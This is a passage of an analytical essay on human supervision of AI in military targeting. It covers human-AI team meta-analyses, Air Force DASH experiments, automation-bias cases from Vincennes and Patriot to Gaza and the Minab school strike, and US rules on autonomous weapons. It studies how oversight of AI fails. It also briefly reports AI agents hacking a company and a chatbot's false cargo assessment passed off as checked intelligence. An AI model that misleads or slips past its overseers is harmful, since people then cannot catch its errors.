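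In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, had been no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong machine alone, and even strong players with a machine and a worse process.

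Supporters of teaming cite that tournament, but advocates of automation point out that engines then kept improving until no human could compete with them. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw. If a person can still improve on a good engine's moves, it seldom changes the result. Tournaments that mix teams and lone engines are now rare, so there is little recent evidence on whether the best team still outperforms an engine alone. In terms of the condition above, *p* rose until the reviewer had almost nothing left to correct.

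The amateur chess players mainly compared several engines and decided which positions to search more deeply, rather than vetoing moves. That role lasted longer than checking for blunders, but it seems to have shrunk too. Human partners may be more useful in war than they were in chess, because enemies adapt, whereas chess engines have had decades to master the same rules.

### A hundred experiments, then four hundred papers

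*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed on many ordinary tasks. Most used older AI that classifies or predicts rather than writes, so the results are partly out of date.

The human-machine teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team outscored about 74 percent of the people working alone. But the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever partner, human or machine, was better alone.

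When people had to choose among fixed options, the teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the teams beat the better partner by 0.19. Chance could explain that gain, which rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which a machine can do. People can also keep the good parts of a draft and discard the rest, as with the list of plans.

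It mattered even more which partner was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the teams beat both partners, by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's, by 0.54. Two cases from a single set of experiments, with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
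| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made on the birds, or 63 percent, to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 4 right answers in every 100 to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task, unlike those who are bad at it, also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

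That finding weakens the case for making a very accurate weapon safer by adding a person who is worse at the task. But in more than 95 percent of the systems, the machine gave advice on the whole decision and a person then made it. Only three experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the job in advance. Those teams came out 0.22 ahead of the better partner on average, but the experiments produced only four results, so this could easily be luck. The study is therefore good evidence about people who review a machine's advice, but poor evidence about the division of labour that Goldfarb and Lindsay, or Fitts before them, had in mind. It also excluded tasks that one partner couldn't do at all without the other.

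The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and a run in October 2026 covered 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but again fell short of the better partner working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments cuts the shortfall to 0.20. The two studies cover different experiments and their margins of error overlap, so the results don't show that teams have got worse since 2024.

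The new evidence gives somewhat more support to dividing the work. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up rather than a finding, since those experiments may have differed in other ways and the researchers made many comparisons. Their agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. Because the study includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models it covers are probably older than the ones armies are now buying.

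Of 451 experiments that compared a human-AI team with people alone, only 54 also tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the team outperforms the machine.

### Battle managers and their software

The US Air Force's best-known experiments on human-machine teams have the same gap. The series, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), has run in Las Vegas since 2025. Software developers spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the battle managers try the tools in simulated combat.

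*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools, then a similar one with tools from four companies and an Air Force team. They had to decide which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield that might need to be attacked, rescued or resupplied. The second experiment, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets and, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025), also compared crews with and without the software. In the third, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from seven teams produced full courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike,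 moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship.

| | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Crews decided seven times faster with the software | Three times as many valid solutions, with the software's error rate about equal to people's |
| Second | Software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, and staff produced 3 in about 16 minutes | Officially as accurate as people, though some plans would not have worked |
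| Third | Software took under a minute, and people took about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's |

The figures for plans in the second experiment come from Major General Robert Claude, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and concluded that a person would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. Subtle mistakes make a good reviewer more useful, but they are also the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss. Fixing the software may help more than adding a reviewer. In one case, changing an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The reviewer who catches half the bad plans and rejects a tenth of the good ones would have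 raised it to only about 81 percent.

The gap of 97 to 48 percent in the third experiment is striking. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, on how much the tools improved speed and quality. But Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the crews and the software received about 20 pages of background, which the crews partly forgot. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The comparison was also between the best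 tool and typical people, which is like judging human planners by only the best crew.

Even so, a reviewer would find it hard to improve on a tool whose plans are viable 97 percent of the time. A reviewer who could only accept or reject each plan would have to be more than 32 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. These crews produced viable plans less than half the time, though recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one. If they could choose from a list of plans, they would only have to reject bad plans at a higher rate than good ones.

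Producing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13, each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, and a mistake at any step ruined the plan, only about 67 percent of the plans (0.97^13) would be good. To improve on the software alone, a reviewer of the finished plan would then need to be only about twice as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. People may therefore contribute more to a long chain of good tools than to any one of them, provided they can still find a mistake made many steps earlier.

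The Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026, in an experiment that linked three kinds of tool. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who said his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Another DASH in July collected data on the crews' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

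None of the published results from the three 2025 experiments compares a human-machine team with the software alone. The first two experiments compared crews with and without the software, and the figures from the third compare people with software. The results strongly support giving battle managers these tools, but they can't show whether the battle managers improved what the tools produced. Some may have, since Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The Air Force could test this by having experts score the software's plans before and after the crews work on them, without telling the experts which are which.

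### What to measure before assigning a task

A designer deciding whether to put a person in the loop needs results for the person alone, the machine alone and the two as a team, all on the same cases. Comparing the team with the person shows whether to buy the machine, but the designer has to compare the team with the machine to learn whether the person improves the decisions.

The designer also needs to know *a* and *b* to decide what to change. A reviewer with a low *a* may need better information or more time, while one with a high *b* may need a rule to intervene only when sure. The simplest way to estimate both is to record the machine's answer before anyone sees it and later check which reversals were right. That works in exercises, but in combat people often never find out the right answer. If an officer vetoes a shot and the aircraft flies away, the crew may never learn what it was.

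Accurate machines are harder to test because they make few errors. A machine that is 97 percent accurate will make about three mistakes in a hundred cases, far too few to estimate *a*. Testers can plant extra mistakes, but these must be as subtle as the real ones, or the reviewer will seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Testers should also have someone play the enemy and try to fool the machine, since its accuracy on ordinary cases may be a poor predictor of its accuracy against deception.

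The comparison then has to weigh how much harm each kind of mistake does. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people involved even if the machine is more accurate on average, as long as they prevent some of the rare disasters. Delay matters too, because a review that improves accuracy by two points may still leave a ship no time for a second shot. Bellotti suggests an error budget, which sets in advance how many mistakes a mission can survive in a given period. If the machine alone would exceed the budget and the human-machine team wouldn't, the reviewer is necessary. If both would exceed it, the army shouldn't automate the task yet.

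The designer should also test more than one way to involve people. An officer who makes a weapon less accurate by reviewing each shot might still make it safer by choosing where and when to switch it on. Another who judges single radar tracks poorly might be good at choosing among ten plans.

These measurements go out of date, because new software changes *p* and a change in the enemy's tactics can alter all three numbers. Reviewers' skill can change too. Intelligence analysts told Bellotti's team that senior analysts got their judgment from years of dull entry-level work, which is the work armies want to automate first. A trial run today would measure reviewers who learned the job before the machine arrived, and their replacements may catch fewer of its mistakes.

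## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

Real supervisors may catch far fewer than half of a machine's errors, although assuming they catch half makes the arithmetic easy. There is a serious argument that a human in the loop is often no safeguard.

### Why supervision fails

People defer to machines, and expertise only partly protects them from doing so. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded about 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

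Automation bias can also make people miss things that the machine hasn't flagged. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some of the students had a computer aid that usually flagged anything needing a response. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time. Students without an aid noticed the same events 97 percent of the time.

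Watching for rare events is tiring too. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, found that people missed noticeably more signals after their first half-hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. So a supervisor is likely to miss a larger share of a machine's errors when the machine makes fewer of them.

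Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and a 2025 study of Polish hospitals suggests that this can happen within months. Before the hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors found them in 28 percent of patients. Afterwards, doctors at the same hospitals found them in 22 percent of patients when working without the AI. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

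Human supervisors can also take the blame for accidents they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds is in a similar position, because the officer signs off on each decision but has very little control over it.

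### Three crews and their machines

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings show a steady climb at an airliner's speed and a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft send.

The crew believed otherwise. One sailor reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Another looked for the flight in a timetable and overlooked it. Others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Two missiles killed all 290 people on the aircraft.

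Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a failure to trust a machine, and write that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner. That slightly overstates what Aegis did. It had the right data, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Its large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare successive altitudes during a gunfight. The case counts against human judgment under stress, but it doesn't show that an automatic system would have spared the airliner. The ship had already labeled the aircraft an assumed enemy, and an automatic mode works from the labels and settings that people give it.

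In the Patriot incidents of 2003, the crews trusted machines that were wrong. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The Tornado's identification transponder sent no reply, probably because of a fault, and the battery had only a roundabout radio link to its headquarters. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited for its course to change.

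On 2 April another Patriot display showed an incoming missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, apparently as a precaution. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The psychologist John Hawley argues that the Army turned its operators into supervisors without teaching them to supervise. They trained mostly on fixed drills in which the right response was to follow the computer, although earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft.

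The crews also faced a high risk of false alarms because allied flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. At a hypothetical error rate of just one sortie in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, the computer would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew that trusted the computer every time would have fired on allied aircraft.

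Stanislav Petrov caught a machine's error after considering how likely an attack was. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when computers reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. They rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had only minutes to judge it, because Soviet leaders would need time to decide on a response before any missiles landed. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

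Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who insist on human control of nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov had advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. He was an engineer who knew that the warning system was new and not very mature. He could check its warning against ground radar, which showed nothing. He also thought that a real American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Even so, he later put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50, and said that colleagues with purely military training might have reported one.

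Petrov overruled a machine that was wrong, the Patriot crews followed machines that were wrong, and the Vincennes crew misread correct data from theirs. The time available doesn't explain the difference very well, since Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had more than three times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Petrov's advantage was that he had separate evidence and a good idea of how his machine could fail.

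### Cadets and the public

Experiments can show how common this kind of deference is. In 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for a study published in 2024. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the study's questions about AI correctly, so there were few real experts for comparison.

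In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. Some were told that their adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still going on. The advice was right or wrong at random.

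In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the results were:

| Share of rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The top row understates how often people followed wrong advice, because it also counts rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for differences between the groups, cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Cadets also, sensibly, switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing.

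Many of the cadets who appear in the bottom row as rejecting good advice may simply have got the answer right before they heard it. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, meaning distrust of the machine. But each cadet did five easy rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 520 easy rounds with AI advice across all cadets. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

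The result for automation bias is more solid, though it comes from only 20 bad switches by cadets. It gives some reason to think training helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the cadets volunteered, were better at the task, and took the test three years after the public did. The conditions also favoured the cadets, who chose their own answers before getting the AI's advice, whereas most targeting software shows its answer first. The AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when the machine fails to raise an alarm.

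### Twenty seconds a target

Supervisors in a real campaign may have hundreds of decisions to review. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI in the war in Gaza. They said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers spent 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. Keating describes their role as a "rubber stamp" for a system that erred as much as 10 percent of the time.

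At a 10 percent error rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 wrong ones. Checking that the target is male can catch an error only when the machine has picked a woman, so it would have missed nearly all the men the machine had misidentified.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. Outsiders haven't been able to check the records. If the later account is right, the results were due less to automation bias and more to a deliberate decision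 to tolerate errors.

Whatever happened in Gaza, it is easy to work out what a longer check would cost. For 1,000 targets in one day:

| Time per target | Total reviewing time | Reviewers needed, working 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 |

Twenty-one reviewers is a small number compared with the staff that targeting software can free up. Palantir built the US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in one American army corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that frees up 2,000 people could assign 200 of them to checking, which would allow an hour and a half for each of 1,000 targets.

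### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon's inquiry has produced a detailed account, which anonymous officials described to the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026) and other outlets.

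- The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows bright paint and a football pitch.
- In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting, as NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* explains. The database went on describing the site as a military one.
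- In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
- The school went into Maven with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day (NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*).
- Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to point out old or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. It didn't. The units responsible for protecting civilians had lost staff and never reviewed the site.

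Officials disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers blame the people who compiled the target lists, and add that an internet search would have turned up the school. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data, and there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. These accounts are mostly compatible with the leaks from the inquiry. People supplied the wrong label, the software passed it on, and some of those who might have questioned it assumed the software had already checked it, much as the students stopped watching their gauges because they had an aid.

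The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans keep the final authority over what to attack. The former CIA director David Petraeus believes that a human decided in this case. That may well be true, but a reviewer who checks a target against the database it came from will confirm any mistake the database contains. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. With no older satellite images to compare, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

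The enemy can hardly be blamed for the rush either, because the school had been there for years and the decision could have taken longer. The pace continued, and 13,000 targets were struck in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as intended but that the people using it might be unable to keep up. Yet 13,000 targets in a month is about 430 a day, and nine people working eight-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each. Proper checks of satellite images and legal questions would take longer, but the limit was at least partly within commanders' control.

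Much of this could still change. NPR confirmed that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026), but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials meant to withhold the full report until after the elections. The claim that staff relied too much on AI therefore comes from people describing a document the public hadn't seen.

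### The Chinese ship

In the second case from that war, the supervisors caught the error, but only just. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report from that spring, which warned American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst working for special operations forces in the Pacific asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about a ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which other officials treated like any other. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked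 more closely, found that AI had helped to produce the report, and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. People would probably have asked where the chatbot's answer came from if it had been labeled as a chatbot's, but in the usual format it looked like work that analysts had already checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

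This account also calls for some caution because CNN relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", and couldn't establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used. Keating notes that the public doesn't know exactly how the error came to light. That is unfortunate, because whoever found it caught an error that earlier readers of the report had missed.

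### What might make supervision work

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn accepts that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, but she doesn't conclude that people are useless as supervisors. She argues that the main dangers come from how people and machines work together, and that armies can change this through design, testing and training. Her example of good design is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, during which the pilot watches closely but doesn't touch the stick, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

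This is a good argument against the view that the Patriot shootdowns were inevitable, since the Army could have chosen different drills. But knowing why supervision failed doesn't prove that better supervision would succeed, and the evidence for the usual remedies is mixed.

Giving reviewers information independent of the machine is the best-supported way to help them catch its errors. Petrov had ground radar, while reviewers of the Minab target apparently had the same stale record as the software. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently, and that explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance on AI, for example by making people decide before they saw its answer. People liked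 those designs less, which may be why such designs are uncommon.

Zee News and Keating both report that, since the Minab strike, Palantir has developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. These tools could have caught the outdated label if they had searched beyond the targeting database. But reviewers could defer to these tools too, so an army would need to test whether its staff still look at the pictures themselves.

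More time is a weak remedy by itself. Captain Rogers had time to notice that the airliner was climbing, but more mistakes accumulated instead. A reviewer who gets ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, but only the same screen, may just take longer to approve the target. Extra time helps when the reviewer can use it to check other evidence, such as by comparing old and new satellite images or telephoning the analyst who last studied the site.

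Practice without the machine should slow the loss of skill, and research on airline pilots suggests what to practise. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a simulator and turned off much of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a bit rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising that an instrument had failed. By analogy, an air-defence crew should spend less of its practice pressing buttons and more of it identifying aircraft from raw data. Nobody seems to have measured how much such practice a targeting staff would need.

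One way to deal with the rarity of real errors is to plant fake ones. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. An experiment that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993 suggests why this might work. People monitoring an automated system whose reliability varied detected 82 percent of its failures, compared with 33 percent for those whose system was consistently reliable. Later work by Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin found that experiencing failures in training made people check more carefully, though some still followed the machine when it was wrong. Planting errors in a targeting system is dangerous because a false target could reach a launcher. It is much safer in exercises, or in a review queue where software removes the planted targets before anyone can act on them.

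The last remedy is to give supervisors the authority to refuse, and to make refusing bearable. Adding a second person isn't enough. In a 2000 study by Skitka's team, pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the machine had failed to report. In another experiment, however, people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. It therefore matters what an army holds its staff accountable for. If commanders ask only how many targets a cell has processed, a reviewer who stops to check will seem to be performing badly.

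There is little direct evidence about refusal in war, and Petrov's career is not encouraging, since his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm. But an army can count how often its reviewers reject a target. If a system is wrong about 10 percent of the time and a cell has approved all of its last 1,000 targets, about 100 of those approvals were mistakes.

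## How rules define human oversight of weapons, and what would make it work

People who review targets need the authority to refuse them, and enough time and information to judge them well. A useful rule on human oversight therefore specifies who must decide what, when, and with what information. The rules that governments have written or are still debating usually leave at least one of these unspecified.

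### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its basic standard is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it is much more specific about decisions before an attack.

| When | Who decides | What they have to establish |
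|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to anything that isn't a target. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures, support the claims for the weapon. Operators can understand its controls, engineers can quickly correct its behaviour, and lawyers have reviewed it again. |
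| Before use | The armed service that owns the weapon, and the commander of the forces using it | Operators have the right training, and the planned use stays within what the reviewers approved. |
| During an attack | Commanders and operators | The attack complies with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. |

The three senior officials see plans, test results and legal advice, but they can't know the circumstances of a particular attack. The operator may know them, but the directive requires only that the operator have training, understandable controls and feedback on what the system is doing. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must break off or get more input from an operator.

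Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, drones or crewed ships against objects such as missiles. Phalanx falls under the exemption for supervised weapons when it fires at missiles and an officer can stop it. A loitering drone, which circles an area until it finds something to attack, is exempt if an operator must select each target. If it also has a mode in which it selects targets itself, it needs the review.

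The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. A program that attacked enemy networks by itself would therefore not need these reviews, even though OpenAI's agents have already shown that such programs can break into a real company. The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, which seems to exclude Maven, the software that recommended the school in Minab as a target.

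The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright. The three officials could approve a drone that hunts people by itself. It would need the senior review because the exemptions for lethal autonomous weapons cover only those that attack objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive also sets a goal of reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything.

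A flexible standard makes some sense, since a strike in a city calls for far more human judgment than shooting down an incoming missile. But someone then has to write down what the standard means for each weapon, and the directive doesn't require the reviewers to publish that.

### A revision that hasn't appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a revision by early December. It may have revised the directive without announcing it, as NDTV reported it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

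Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned that weaker reviews could lead to accidents that kill American troops, allies or civilians. He added that an enemy might cause such accidents on purpose. For example, an enemy that knew which decoy would fool an American drone could lure it into attacking a village in a country that hosts an American base. The host might then close the base, which would help the enemy more than destroying the drone would.

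Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They included whether allies had heard about autonomous weapons in their territory, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software that only recommends targets. The week after he sent the letter, he told the news site NOTUS that he hadn't heard back.

That article, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, also quotes Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and whose surveys on trust in AI appeared earlier. Horowitz is less worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, though he would still like Congress to make the human role in decisions to use force a legal requirement. His trust is reasonable where unreliable weapons would lose battles, but wanting reliable weapons isn't always enough. The US Army sent Patriot to Iraq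 in 2003 after tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft.

A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. This claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's category of autonomous weapons. The revised targeting doctrine, which is more candid, warns that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas", according to NDTV. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

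### What Congress might add

Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of it into law, in text it included in its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The text keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

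The committee gives those phrases more content than the directive does. Systems would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop them
- include a fail-safe way to switch to manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor what the system is doing
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

This comes close to making a human on the loop the legal minimum. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, which reportedly had no antenna, would presumably not meet it. A drone that loses its link to jamming is a harder case, because it was designed to be supervised but nobody can supervise it at that moment. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" doesn't settle what the drone should do after losing the link.

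The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. It would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of its most useful parts, because armies learn little from near misses that nobody writes down. According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That goes beyond Directive 3000.09, but the bill doesn't explain what the judgment should consist of.

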